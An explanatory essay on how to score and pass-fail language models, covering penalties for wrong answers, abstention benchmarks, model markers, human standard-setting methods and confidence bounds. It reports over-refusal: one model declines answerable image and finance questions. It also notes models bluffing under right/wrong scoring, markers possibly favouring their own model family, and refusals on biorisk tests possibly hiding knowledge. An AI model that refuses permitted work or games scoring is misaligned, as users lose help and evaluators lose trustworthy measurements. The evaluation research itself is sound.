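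If a wrong answer and "I don't know" both score 0, a model with any chance of being right does better on average by guessing. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argued that this helps explain why models state falsehoods with confidence. They imagine two models with the same knowledge, one that admits when it is unsure and one that always guesses. The one that guesses scores higher on nearly every popular test, and developers train and choose models partly by such scores. Nine of the ten influential benchmarks the paper examined used right/wrong marking. The tenth, WildBench, rates answers from 1 to 10, and its instructions could place "I don't know" below a fair answer containing factual errors.

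"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes stating a confidence threshold *t* in the question. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points. If the agent has probability *p* of being right, its expected gain from answering is *p* − (1 − *p*)*t*/(1 − *t*), which is positive exactly when *p* is greater than *t*. The penalty is 1 point at a threshold of 0.5, 3 at 0.75 and 9 at 0.9. Exams for people have also penalized wrong answers, including India's JEE and, in earlier years, the American SAT.

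*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) compared two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The last two columns below give each model's average under right/wrong marking and under the scores of 1, 0.1 and 0.3 used above.

| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer | Right/wrong average | Average with 1, 0.1 and 0.3 |
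|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% | 0.16 | 0.37 |
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% | 0.21 | 0.29 |

Right/wrong marking puts o4-mini ahead, although it was wrong on more than three quarters of the questions. When both models were instructed always to guess, GPT-5-mini's accuracy rose 5.8 points to 21.8%, overtaking o4-mini's. GPT-5-mini answered an extra 62% or so of the questions, but only around 9% of those extra guesses were right. That is well below the 22% threshold, so its earlier abstentions were sensible under those scores.

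The 2026 paper also tried a simple way to reduce mistakes by having a model answer twice and abstain if its answers disagreed. This lowered Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 71% to 61%, so a developer looking only at accuracy would reject it. When the question stated a penalty of 1 point per mistake, the method raised the model's average score from 0.46 to 0.55. Without the method, all four frontier models tested scored worse at penalties of 3 and 9 points than if they had abstained on every question.

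The incentive to guess follows from arithmetic, but how much it contributes to models' mistakes has to be measured. Training experiments provide some evidence that it does contribute. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a moderate reward for "I don't know" during training reduced wrong answers without severely harming performance, particularly in larger models.

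### Whether models respond to the stated scores

A stated penalty only helps if the agent takes it into account. The four frontier models mostly abstained more as the threshold rose. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) found that 12 versions of small open models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, responded much less to the threshold. At a threshold of 0.75, adding a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 changed the rate by less than one percentage point.

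Without the line, the models abstained slightly less at the higher threshold. On up to 40% of the questions put to one version, its decisions did not fit any consistent use of the threshold. For example, it declined to answer at a low threshold but answered at a higher one. Even when Moon told the models how likely a given answer was to be right, so that they only had to compare two numbers, their decisions barely depended on the threshold.

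These models are small, and larger ones may follow the rule better. But the result means an examiner can't take a high abstention rate as a sign that an agent has weighed its chances. It also makes the exact wording of the instructions part of the test, so every agent should get the same wording.

### How often models abstain, and when

In 2025 the main complaint was that models answered when they shouldn't. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 datasets that included questions with unknown answers, false premises or missing information. Larger models were hardly better at abstaining, and training models to reason made abstention worse by 24% on average. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026) found a similar problem with instructions that robots could not properly carry out, such as those naming an object missing from the scene. The best of six models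 abstained on 39% of these instructions, and GPT-5.4 abstained less often with more reasoning effort.

AA-Omniscience measures the problem on questions that do have answers. It has 6,000 questions on 42 topics, with instructions that it is better to abstain than to be wrong. The main score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. In November 2025 only three of 36 models scored above zero, so a model that declined every question would have scored zero and come fourth. Jackson and colleagues also report a hallucination rate, which is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model didn't get right. GPT-5 answered 39% of the questions correctly, a joint record, but its hallucination rate was 81%.

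Models have improved a lot since. In Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, an October 2026 version without the questions that had become too easy, Gemini 4 Carbon leads with a net score of 54 and a hallucination rate of 11%, so it was right on about 59% of the questions and wrong on about 5%. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68%, but a net score of only 46, so it was wrong on about 22% of the questions, or roughly two thirds of those it didn't get right.

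Whether Claude Fable 5.1 or Gemini 4 Carbon did better depends on the score given to "I don't know". If it scores 0.3 and a mistake scores 0.1, Claude averages about 0.73 and Gemini about 0.70, counting any response that is neither correct nor a mistake as an abstention. If "I don't know" scores 0.5 instead, Gemini leads by about 0.78 to 0.75. With a passing grade of 0.76, Gemini would fail in the first case and pass in the second.

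Some recent models decline to answer when they don't need to. *EarthRecord* (2026) asked models about land changes visible in satellite images. Ten models correctly declined in at least 30 of 36 runs where the evidence was insufficient. But GPT-6 Astra also declined in 39% of runs on questions that required recognising something in the images, mostly without viewing one. In an exam on satellite images, this would look more like refusing to take the exam than honestly not knowing the answers.

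*Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) compared how often models abstained on multiple-choice questions before and after replacing the right answer with a wrong one. With the right answer available, eight models abstained at rates from 0% to 63%. Removing it raised the rate by only about 5 percentage points on average, and the rise was statistically significant for just two models. Much of the difference between models therefore seems to reflect how readily they decline to answer in general, largely regardless of whether a right answer is available.

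*PhantomBench* (2026) asked models about concepts that don't exist and found that their responses reliably predicted how they handled rare real concepts. An examiner could add a few questions about invented compounds to a chemistry test. The best answer to these would be that no such compound is known.

### Guessing among listed options

On a question with four options, an agent that knows nothing is right a quarter of the time. The usual correction for chance assumes that the agent either knows the answer or picks blindly among *k* options. If its observed share of right answers is *a*, the share it knows is

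(*a* − 1/*k*) / (1 − 1/*k*)

If an agent answers 84 out of 100 four-option questions correctly, its corrected score is (0.84 − 0.25)/0.75, or about 79%, so the correction takes it from above a passing grade of 0.8 to below it. Subtracting a third of a point for each of the 16 mistakes gives the same result, and is the penalty Kalai and colleagues would attach to a threshold of 25%. Since the scoring function can't go below 0, an examiner who averages right/wrong scores may prefer to leave those scores unchanged and raise the passing grade from 0.8 to 0.85.

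Multiple choice also affects what "I don't know" should score. If a mistake scores 0.1, a blind guess among four options scores 0.25 + 0.075 = 0.325 on average, more than the 0.3 for abstaining. On a true/false question, a blind guess averages 0.55. An agent that knows the scoring rules but has no idea of the answer should guess unless "I don't know" scores more than the average for a blind guess.

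The assumption behind the correction is crude. An agent that can rule out two of the four options is right half the time, and its corrected score implies that it knows the answers to a third of such questions. An agent with a common misconception may pick the tempting wrong option every time and do worse than chance. Tasks without listed options can also be open to guessing. Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, count a task as vulnerable to guessing if it has a small set of possible answers or its wording unintentionally narrows the plausible ones.

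*FinCutBench* (2026) asked several models 1,800 four-option financial questions from January to September 2026, three times each, with and without an "I don't know" option. When GPT-6 Astra had to choose an answer, it got 53.8% right, or 38% after the correction for guessing. When it could choose "I don't know", it did so 96.4% of the time and was right on 98.4% of the few questions it answered. Evidently, it could still guess better than chance on many of the questions it declined.

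If a correct answer scores 1, a wrong answer 0.1 and "I don't know" 0.3, GPT-6 Astra would average 0.58 when forced to choose and 0.32 when free to abstain. Abstaining would raise its average only if "I don't know" scored more than about 0.57. It is debatable whether a hunch that is right half the time is part of understanding finance, but the examiner must take a position when choosing the score for "I don't know".

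A model may choose an option because of its position or wording. Artificial Analysis runs a separate test of whether moving or rewording the options changes a model's choice. An examiner can do the same on a small scale by shuffling the options and asking again.

### People and models as markers

Leyton-Brown and Shoham put the cost of human marking at $5 to $50 per answer, or $5,000 to $50,000 for 1,000 answers. A program that searches for the expected answer is nearly free, but it can easily mark an answer wrongly because of its phrasing. Most large tests therefore use a language model to compare each answer with a reference answer.

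Marking by a language model works well on short factual questions. Moon labelled a sample of replies without knowing which model had written them or how the automatic markers had scored them, and used a Claude model as a second rater. On 240 random replies, the main marker, a Qwen model, agreed with the final labels 97.1% of the time, compared with 95.4% for a second model and 83.8% for a simple matching program. Replacing the main marker with the matching program changed the outcome of two of Moon's seven planned tests, even though the answers stayed the same.

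A marker that agrees with the labels on most random replies can agree less often on difficult ones. The Qwen model's agreement with the labels fell to 86.7% on 60 replies where it and the matching program disagreed. The examiner should also decide in advance what counts as an abstention, because "Probably 1947, but I'm not certain" could be marked as right, wrong or "I don't know".

Model markers also have biases. Kalai and colleagues (2026) note that model markers sometimes accept long wrong answers, even in mathematics, which favours agents that bluff at length. A marker might also be lenient towards models from its own family. Jackson and colleagues chose Gemini 2.5 Flash as their marker because it agreed with human marking better than the three other models they tried, but some of the models it marked were also Gemini models. An examiner can check for favouritism by having people mark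 a sample of answers from each model family.

Human markers are not a perfect standard either. Mohl and colleagues studied a related task, finding flaws in benchmarks. When planning their search, they cautiously assumed that a human reviewer would catch 80% of violations and an AI checker 50%. In their final test, the reviewers could see the AI checkers' output, which may have influenced their judgements. For an exam, it is better for two people to mark the same answers independently before seeing the model's marks.

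### Correcting the average for marking errors

An examiner who knows how often the marker errs can correct the average score. Suppose an agent answers 1,000 questions, and the marker marks 800 answers right and 200 wrong. If a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one scores 0.1, the average is 0.82, just above a passing grade of 0.8. Human checks have shown that this marker accepts 99% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones.

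If *x* of the 1,000 answers are really right, the marker should accept 0.99*x* + 0.20(1,000 − *x*) of them. Setting this equal to 800 gives 0.79*x* = 600, so *x* is about 759. The corrected average is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.759 = 0.78, which puts the agent below the passing grade. This marker marks about 94% of the answers correctly, not far from the rates that Moon found, but nearly all its errors favour the agent.

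The corrected figure is only as accurate as the estimated error rates. If the 20% comes from people checking 100 wrong answers, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 12% to 28%. At 12% the corrected average is just over 0.80, and at 28% it is 0.76. The examiner would need to check more wrong answers before reaching a verdict this close to the passing grade.

When a test allows partial credit and "I don't know", correcting the scores directly is simpler. People re-mark a random sample of the agent's answers, and the examiner subtracts the average amount by which the marker scored them too high from the agent's average score. If that amount is 0.04, an average of 0.82 becomes 0.78. The sample should come from the agent under test, because a marker that is lenient towards long answers will make more errors on a wordy agent than on a terse one. This corrects only the average, and even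 a few answers wrongly marked 0 can matter far more for the ridiculousness limit than for the average.

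## Setting the passing grade

Leyton-Brown and Shoham suggest 0.7 as a possible passing grade but don't argue for it over 0.6. An agent with an expected score of 0.65 would count as understanding the subject if the passing grade were 0.6, but not if it were 0.7. Educational testers have looked for defensible passing grades since at least the 1950s and have invented dozens of methods, all of which depend on somebody's judgement.

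Some testers set pass marks with hardly any thought. Glass (1976), in *Standards and Criteria*, recalls one testing specialist who always required two thirds correct answers because he was a sort of "liberal guy", another who required 70%, and a third who required 90%. None of them considered how hard the questions would be. Other testers start at 100% and subtract something for lapses, as the educator Ralph Tyler did in 1973 when he subtracted 15 points. Glass calls this "counting backwards from 100%".

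A passing percentage means little until the examiner has fixed the questions and the scoring. In two questions on the Stanford Reading Test, second graders had to pick out a word spelled with "ir" when they heard it. For "girl", 88% chose correctly, but for "firm" only 56% did. A pass mark of 80% would therefore be much easier to reach on a test full of questions like "girl" than on one full of questions like "firm". If a right answer scores 1 and an ordinary mistake scores 0.1, a passing grade of 0.7 requires about 67% right answers, and a grade of 0.6 requires about 56%.

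### The Angoff method

In 1971, William Angoff described a method for setting a passing grade. Judges who know the subject imagine a person just good enough to pass, and estimate the probability that this person would answer each question correctly. The sum of these probabilities is the passing grade.

Cizek's *Setting Passing Scores* (1996), a teaching module for testers, gives an example with 13 judges and 10 questions. The most lenient judge's final estimates were 0.7, 0.8, 0.6, 0.7, 0.7, 0.5, 0.5, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5, which add up to a cut-off of 6.3 right answers. The other judges' totals ranged from 6.9 to 7.9, and the average over all 13 was 7.38, or 73.8%. Since scores on this test are whole numbers, a candidate needs 8 right answers to pass.

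The judges had rated every question twice. Their first-round totals ranged more widely, from 5.7 to 8.2, which suggests that a different panel of 13 could easily have set a passing grade three or four percentage points higher or lower. The closer agreement in the second round is weaker evidence than it looks because, as Linn (2003) points out in *Performance Standards*, judges usually discuss their ratings between rounds, so their later judgements are no longer independent.

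An examiner can use the same method to set a passing grade for understanding. If the judges expect a barely qualified person to answer 73.8% of the questions in the scope correctly, and mistakes score 0.1, the passing grade is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.738 = 0.76. If the questions have different weights, the examiner weights each estimate by the weight of its question. If the scope has too many questions to rate, such as trillions, the judges can rate a random sample.

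The method assumes that judges can picture a barely qualified person and keep the same picture in mind from question to question. In 1993 a National Academy of Education report on the main US national school assessment found some evidence that they can't, and called the method "fundamentally flawed". Several measurement experts defended the method. According to Cizek, three years later researchers had done little to test the report's criticisms.

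### Why Nedelsky's method sets low standards

Leo Nedelsky's method, from 1954, works only for multiple-choice questions. Judges cross out the options the weakest passing student should be able to reject, and assume the student guesses among the rest. If three of five options remain, the student has a one-in-three chance of being right. On a test of 50 such questions, the student would get about 17 right on average, so the passing grade is 17, or 34%.

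The cut-off comes out low because judges cannot give a question a probability between 0.5, for two options left, and 1, for one option left. They seldom choose 1, since that would mean every passing student is certain to get the question right. Nedelsky knew the standard was lenient and recommended raising it by about one standard deviation of the guessing student's score, which measures how much luck typically moves that score. In this example, the standard deviation is 3.3 questions, which raises the cut-off to 20.

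In a 1976 experiment that Glass describes, the same eight judges set pass marks for a 180-question professional examination by two methods. Nedelsky's method gave a pass mark of 46% and Robert Ebel's gave 69%. In Ebel's method, judges sort the questions by difficulty and relevance and estimate a success rate for each group. Glass calculated that 63% of candidates would pass at the lower mark and 7% at the higher one, but he had to assume the distribution of scores. For a real group of surgery candidates, Shepard reports failure rates of 23% with Nedelsky's method and 46% with a variant of Ebel's. She also mentions that a committee examining landscape architects switched from Angoff's method to Nedelsky's to let more candidates pass.

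### Comparing people who know the subject with people who don't

The contrasting-groups method relies on judgments about people instead of questions. Teachers use what they know about their students apart from the test to identify some who have clearly mastered the subject and some who clearly haven't. Both groups then take the test, and the examiner sets the passing grade where their score distributions cross, which minimizes classification errors.

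Teachers are more used to judging students than to estimating probabilities, but their judgements still determine the cut-off, which rises if they count doubtful students as non-masters. Shepard describes an 11th-grade mathematics test in New Jersey on which the scores of masters and non-masters overlapped so much that the calculated cut-off would have passed every student. One possible reason is that the weakest students had already dropped out, so the students whom teachers classed as non-masters were borderline.

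### The dispute of 1978

Glass published his criticisms in 1978 and started a debate that Cizek describes as short but intense. He held that every cut-off is arbitrary or follows from arbitrary premises, and he particularly attacked the idea of minimal competence. He argued that nobody can name the typing speed below which a person can't work as a secretary, because any speed above zero will have exceptions. He compared minimal competence to the "minimal lethal dose", which toxicologists had given up because no dose kills all the animals of a species while a slightly smaller one kills none.

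He was just as critical of statisticians. Hambleton and Novick, for example, had worked out how to decide whether a student was above a threshold but had not asked where the threshold came from. The same criticism applies to Leyton-Brown and Shoham, who take the passing grade as given and use statistics to limit the risk of a wrong verdict relative to it.

W. James Popham replied to Glass that a judgement need not be capricious. As Shepard summarises his argument, educators can still set reasonable and defensible standards for what they consider acceptable. Other critics of Glass added that a flawed standard is better than none.

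The quarrel was partly about the word "arbitrary". Popham's side agreed that cut-offs depend on judgement. Jaeger had already said in *Measurement Consequences of Selected Standard-Setting Models* in 1976 that "all standard-setting is judgmental". Glass wrote that arbitrariness was "no bogeyman" and should not stop anyone from doing a necessary task, but he thought the available methods made matters worse by giving guesses the appearance of science.

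The results support Glass's view more than Popham's. The eight judges in the 1976 experiment were not careless, but they still produced two pass marks 23 points apart. Similar differences later appeared on a larger scale among American states. A 2001 federal law required each state to report a starting percentage of "proficient" students, based on its own tests and standards and usually taken from one of its weaker schools. Linn found that the figure for 8th-grade mathematics was 7% in Arizona and 74.6% in North Carolina. The gap was much smaller on a common national test, where 21% of Arizona's students and 30% of North Carolina's were proficient.

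Nichols, Twing and colleagues (2010) later defended standard setting, in *Standard-setting methods as measurement processes*, as a way to measure the judges' picture of a student at the passing threshold. Such a measurement could show that judges report their picture consistently, but the picture may still be a poor guide to how much chemistry someone needs.

Glass exempted domain-referenced tests from his criticism, as long as they had no cut-off. His argument therefore applies only to the step from an expected score ("scores 0.78 over this scope") to a verdict ("understands chemistry"). He suggested judging change instead, since people agree more readily that an improvement is good than that a level is good enough. He admitted that someone would then have to decide how large a decline to tolerate.

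### When a test needs no cut-off

Shepard took a middle position in 1980. A good test can validly separate people well above a cut-off from people well below it, but pass/fail distinctions near the cut-off have poor validity because they divide a continuous range of ability at an arbitrary point. She did not expect better methods to fix this. Linn adds that someone who barely passes and someone who barely fails could easily swap places on another version of the test. Uncertainty in the scores is part of the problem, but even with exact scores, an agent at 0.699 would know practically as much as one at 0.701.

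Shepard advised using a cut-off only where a decision requires one. Licensing a doctor requires one, since the doctor either gets the licence or doesn't. A teacher deciding whether a pupil can move on to the next topic also needs one, but it can be rough, because the teacher will soon notice a mistake. Evaluating a school programme doesn't require one. If 10% of students fail reading and 35% fail mathematics, the school may teach reading better or may have set an easier pass mark for it. Pass rates also don't show any progress that doesn't move a student from failing to passing.

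Much testing of language models resembles programme evaluation. If a developer improves a model from 0.50 to 0.79, a passing grade of 0.8 hides the improvement, and a further gain of 0.01 makes the model appear to have gained understanding. Developers can compare two versions of a model by their scores alone, but a school has to make a yes-or-no decision about whether to let pupils use a model as a tutor.

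### What would a barely qualified model be?

Judges can picture a barely qualified student by recalling students they have taught, but they have no such experience with models, which often get different questions wrong. Suppose that half the questions in a scope are easy and half are hard, and that the judges expect a barely qualified student to get 90% of the easy ones and 50% of the hard ones right. The cut-off is then 70%. A model that gets 60% of the easy questions and 85% of the hard ones right scores 72.5% and passes, although it misses four easy questions in ten. Some models of 2025 had a similar weakness in mathematics, as mentioned earlier.

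Jaeger explains that the pattern matters because a score is useful for what else it suggests. He doubts that it is useful by itself to know that somebody recognises exactly 45.2% of the words in a dictionary. Whether that is good enough depends on whether it suggests, for example, that the person can read well and will cope at school. People draw these inferences from experience with other people. A chemistry teacher who sees a score of 72.5% assumes that the student understands the basics, but the same assumption about this model would be wrong.

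The examiner could keep the human cut-off but claim only that the model scores at least as well on average as a barely qualified person. Or the examiner could apply the judges' estimates separately, requiring 90% on the easy questions and 50% on the hard ones. The model fails this stricter test.

The contrasting-groups method doesn't require anyone to imagine a barely qualified model. Chemistry teachers could review real tutoring sessions, sort the models into good and bad tutors, and compare the two groups' test scores to set the cut-off. But there are few independently developed models to sort, and a cut-off based on this year's models may not suit the next ones if those make different kinds of mistakes.

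### Averages, minimums and maximums

The definition of understanding uses an average, so strength in one topic can make up for weakness in another. Glass mentions a New Jersey test on which seventh graders averaged 86% on addition problems written vertically and 46% on those written horizontally. With equal weights, the overall average is 66%, which is 20 points away from each result. The chemistry scope might give 30% of the weight to balancing equations, 30% to molar masses and 40% to acids and bases. An agent that scores 0.95, 0.95 and 0.6 on these topics averages 0.81, so it meets a passing grade of 0.8 despite its poor grasp of acids and bases.

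A separate minimum for each topic, say 0.7, would catch this, but it also gives a good agent more chances to fail through bad luck. If an agent has a 5% chance of falling short by bad luck on each of ten topics, independently, it has a 40% chance of failing at least one. The examiner then needs more questions per topic or lower minimums. The way the examiner divides the topics can also change the verdict. An agent that is good at acids and bad at buffers might pass if they form one topic but fail if they are separate.

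A maximum counts only the agent's best answer. Leyton-Brown and Shoham mention this norm as an edge case for scopes that consist entirely of open problems. They suggest that anyone who settled whether P = NP would need no further evidence of understanding the theory of computing. The restriction to open problems is essential because in an ordinary scope an agent could reach the maximum by answering "what is 1 + 1?". Since one success is enough to pass, an agent that has failed any number of problems might still pass by solving another.

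By this norm, the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which outside computer checks confirmed in November 2026, would be enough to show an understanding of number theory, but it is less clear whose. Levent Alpöge, the Anthropic mathematician who worked with Claude, says he guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", as Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Alpöge and Claude clearly pass together. To decide whether Claude passes alone, an examiner would need a rule about how much guidance an agent may receive, preferably written before the attempt.

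Applying the average norm would still require Claude's score on the rest of number theory, including textbook exercises, standard theorems and other open problems. If the Riemann hypothesis carried a thousandth of the weight, proving it would add at most 0.001 to the expected score. Claude might well score very highly on a random sample of the other questions, but somebody would have to ask them. Few people would bother with a human mathematician, because anyone who proves a famous conjecture almost certainly knows the basics. That inference also comes from experience with people and is less secure for a model.

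### How the purpose moves the threshold

Cizek cites Michael Kane's distinction between a performance standard, the lowest level of performance adequate for some purpose, and a passing score, the test score that represents that level. A model that helps adults with chemistry crossword clues needs less knowledge than one that tutors pupils for an exam, so the same scope can have two passing grades.

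The purpose also determines which mistakes are worse. If a school certifies a bad tutor, pupils learn wrong chemistry, whereas if it rejects a good one, it has to find another. The school therefore has reason to demand a higher score or stronger evidence. If a false pass is eight times as serious as a false fail, then by the earlier calculation the school should be about 89% sure the tutor is good before certifying it.

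When a developer tests whether a model knows how to make biological weapons, a "pass" means that the model has the dangerous knowledge. A false fail is then the more serious error, because it could lead the developer to release the model without adequate safeguards. If a false fail is eight times as serious as a false pass, the developer should treat the model as dangerous once the probability that it has the knowledge exceeds one in nine, or about 11%. Refusals also need careful scoring, because the model may still know the answer.

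Developers' safety frameworks, which set out when a model needs extra safeguards, reflect this. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, has written a template for such frameworks that sets thresholds "significantly below human expert performance". One of its tests asks multiple-choice questions about laboratory protocols, on which human experts score 79%. A model crosses the danger line if it reaches the threshold on any one of the listed tests, much as under a maximum norm.

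Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) describes a developer that tests its model partly with multiple-choice questions and monitors for early signs of dangerous capabilities using an "alert threshold", which the model had not yet reached. Anthropic's *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 reports a range of tests, including knowledge questions and trials of whether the model helped people plan to acquire biological weapons. Anthropic had not shown that the model gave dangerous help, but released it with stricter safeguards because it could not rule this out.

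A fixed percentage can be a misleading passing grade. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* reports that on one hard virology test, expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities. If the passing grade were 70%, a model that scored 50% would count as lacking the knowledge, even though it scored more than twice as high as the experts. A passing grade can also be too low. Epoch AI found that models had come close to perfect scores on most public multiple-choice tests of this kind and clearly exceeded the experts, so a passing grade below expert level on those tests no longer distinguishes between leading models.

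*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) bases its threshold on whether access to a model makes a non-expert materially better at planning a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack than public tools alone would. This gives the threshold a clear purpose, but someone still has to decide how large an improvement is unacceptable.

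## From a sample of questions to a verdict

Once an examiner has fixed the scope, the scoring and the passing grade, they could determine with certainty whether the agent understands by asking every question. But at 1,000 questions a second, the 4 trillion questions in the arithmetic scope would take about 127 years. Leyton-Brown and Shoham therefore use a random sample, which can give high confidence but not certainty.

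An examiner who picks the questions by hand may favor a kind that the agent happens to be good at. If the examiner instead draws them at random according to their weights, the agent can do much better on the sample than on the whole scope only by luck, and this becomes less likely as the sample grows. The size of the scope doesn't matter, so a thousand random questions give as good an estimate of the agent's score on 4 trillion questions as on a million.

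### Three possible verdicts

Suppose the agent has answered *n* questions. Write ŝ for its observed average score and r̂ for the share of its answers that were ridiculous. From each of these the examiner calculates a lower bound L and an upper bound U on the true value over the whole scope. The verdict follows from three rules:

- The agent understands the scope if L(ŝ, n, δ) ≥ PG and U(r̂, n, δ) ≤ RID.
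- The agent does not understand the scope if U(ŝ, n, δ/2) < PG or L(r̂, n, δ/2) > RID.
- Otherwise there is no conclusion, and the examiner needs more questions or a larger error allowance.

School examinations rarely allow an inconclusive verdict, but software testers have begun to use one. *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) proposes the same three verdicts (pass, fail or inconclusive) for checking that an AI agent still works after its developers change it. If the agent succeeds in 90% of its runs and the required rate is 85%, the verdict is inconclusive after 50 or 100 runs and a pass after 200.

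L and U come from a function that measures how badly an observed average *x* fits a true average *y*:

d(x, y) = x ln(x/y) + (1 − x) ln((1 − x)/(1 − y))

The quantity d(*x*, *y*) is 0 when *x* and *y* are equal and grows as they move apart. If an agent's true average is *y*, and *x* is above *y*, its chance of averaging *x* or more on *n* questions is at most e^(−n·d(x, y)), by the Chernoff bound. For example, d(0.85, 0.8) is about 0.0084, so an agent with a true average of 0.8 has at most a 0.023% chance of averaging 0.85 or more on 1,000 questions.

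The bounds turn this reasoning around. They keep every true average that fits the observed one well enough:

L(x, n, δ) = the smallest y for which d(x, y) ≤ ln(1/δ)/n

U(x, n, δ) = the largest y for which d(x, y) ≤ ln(1/δ)/n

No simple formula gives L or U directly, but a computer finds them quickly by trial and error. For an observed average of 0.9 and δ = 0.05, Leyton-Brown and Shoham give these values:

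| Questions | Passes if PG is at most | Fails if PG is above |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.811 | 0.962 |
| 1,000 | 0.875 | 0.924 |
| 10,000 | 0.892 | 0.908 |

The bounds are wider for averages near 0.5, where scores can vary most. An agent that averages 0.5 on 100 questions passes only if PG is at most 0.379 and fails only if it is above 0.633. The simpler Hoeffding bound ignores this difference. With 1,000 questions and an average of 0.9, its lower limit is 0.861 instead of 0.875. (Leyton-Brown and Shoham print 0.845, because their version of the formula leaves out a factor of 2.)

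The chemistry agent averaged 0.85 on 1,000 questions, with a lower bound of 0.821, so it meets the condition on the average at a passing grade of 0.8. At any passing grade between 0.821 and 0.879, its average would have been inconclusive. The agent still doesn't pass the whole test. It gave two ridiculous answers, and with that many, 1,000 questions are too few to show whether it is within the ridiculousness limit.

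### How many questions the average needs

Setting L equal to the passing grade gives the number of questions an agent needs to pass on its average, which is ln(1/δ)/d(ŝ, PG), rounded up. With PG = 0.8 and δ = 0.05:

| Observed average | Questions needed |
|---|---|
| 0.95 | 32 |
| 0.90 | 82 |
| 0.85 | 358 |
| 0.82 | 2,335 |
| 0.81 | 9,465 |

Halving the margin over the passing grade roughly quadruples the number of questions needed. Failing takes slightly more evidence than passing because the fail rule uses δ/2. An agent that averages 0.75 fails after 500 questions. Leyton-Brown and Shoham suggest 1,000 questions as a rule of thumb for estimating the average, which is reasonable unless the agent is close to the passing grade.

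The procedure limits the chance of a wrong verdict, but it doesn't guarantee that a qualified agent will pass. If every answer scores 1 or 0 and the passing grade is 0.8, an agent needs 831 right answers out of 1,000 to pass. An agent with a true average of 0.85 passes about 96% of the time, but one with a true average of 0.82, which also qualifies, passes only about 19% of the time. When it doesn't pass, the result is usually inconclusive.

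Few people would sit an exam of 1,000 questions, and older mastery tests were far shorter. On a ten-item quiz, even a perfect score gives a lower bound of only 0.74, because a student who knows 80% of the domain gets all ten items right about 11% of the time. A teacher can tolerate that risk if the next lesson would reveal a wrong verdict. Wilcox (1980) reviewed methods for choosing a test's length in *Determining the length of a criterion-referenced test* and pointed out that testers first have to decide what they are estimating. They might want the chance of a right answer to a typical item, the share of skills the student has acquired, or the student's position on a scale of ability. The expected score is closest to the first.

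### Why a wrong verdict is unlikely

Leyton-Brown and Shoham prove that the procedure gives a wrong verdict with probability at most δ. Their argument for false passes starts from the fact that an agent that does not qualify violates at least one of the two conditions.

An agent whose true average is below PG can pass only if the lower bound L(ŝ, n, δ) reaches PG and therefore exceeds that average. By the Chernoff bound, this happens with probability at most δ. An agent whose true average is at least PG but whose true rate of ridiculous answers is above RID can pass only if the upper bound on that rate falls below the true rate, which also has probability at most δ. An agent that violates both conditions can pass only if both tests err, so its probability of passing is also at most δ.

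The paper's proof is worded slightly wrongly here, because it treats a false pass as requiring both tests to err at once. That is true only for an agent that violates both conditions. The result still holds, by the argument above.

A qualified agent meets both conditions but fails if either test errs, so the probability of a false fail can be as high as the sum of the two tests' error probabilities. Allowing each test an error probability of δ/2 keeps the total at or below δ. An examiner who worries more about one kind of error could choose an uneven split that also adds up to δ.

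Statisticians call a test that requires success on every part an intersection-union test. *Familial inference* (2022) recounts Roger Berger's 1982 proof that each part can use the same error level as the whole test. *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (2024) applies this rule to product experiments. If a change must pass every safety check, each check can use the full error level, but if improving any one metric counts as success, each metric needs a stricter level.

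The guarantee covers only error from the random choice of questions. If the marker is too lenient or the questions have leaked, the observed average can be far too high even when the sample is large and random.

### How often a pass is right

With an error allowance of 5%, more than 5% of passes can still be wrong. Suppose an examiner tests 1,000 models, of which 100 qualify. If 80% of the qualified models and 5% of the other 900 pass, there are 80 right passes and 45 wrong ones. Only 64% of the 125 passes are right.

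*An investigation of the false discovery rate and the misinterpretation of p-values* (Colquhoun, 2014) uses the same numbers for drug trials. If one candidate drug in ten works, 36% of the positive results are false, compared with only 6% if half of them work. The examiner therefore needs a rough estimate, from outside the test, of what proportion of candidates are likely to qualify.

A 64% chance is too low for a school that wants to be 89% sure before certifying a tutor, as in the earlier calculation about unequal errors. If 10% of the candidates qualify and 80% of those pass, the school needs a false-pass rate of about 1.1% to reach 89%. It can get this by lowering δ, and it can ask more questions so that good tutors still pass as often.

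For most groups of models, 64% is too pessimistic. The 5% is an upper limit on any unqualified agent's chance of passing, and many agents' chances are far lower. On 1,000 right/wrong questions with a passing grade of 0.8, an agent with a true average of 0.7 has practically no chance of getting the 831 right answers needed to pass. Even an agent just below 0.8 passes less than 1% of the time, because the Chernoff bound is conservative. When candidates are this easy to tell apart, or the bounds are this conservative, nearly all passes will be correct. The warning matters more for short tests with less conservative bounds and many candidates just below the passing grade.

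### Other ways to calculate the bounds

Most published error bars for language models use the normal approximation, which assumes that sample averages follow a bell curve and estimates its width from the sample. Several other methods work for right/wrong scores. Wilson's method also uses a bell curve, but calculates its width from each possible true average instead of the observed one. The exact method, also called Clopper-Pearson, uses coin-toss probabilities directly instead of a bell curve. A simple Bayesian method first treats every true average from 0 to 1 as equally likely, then updates on the answers.

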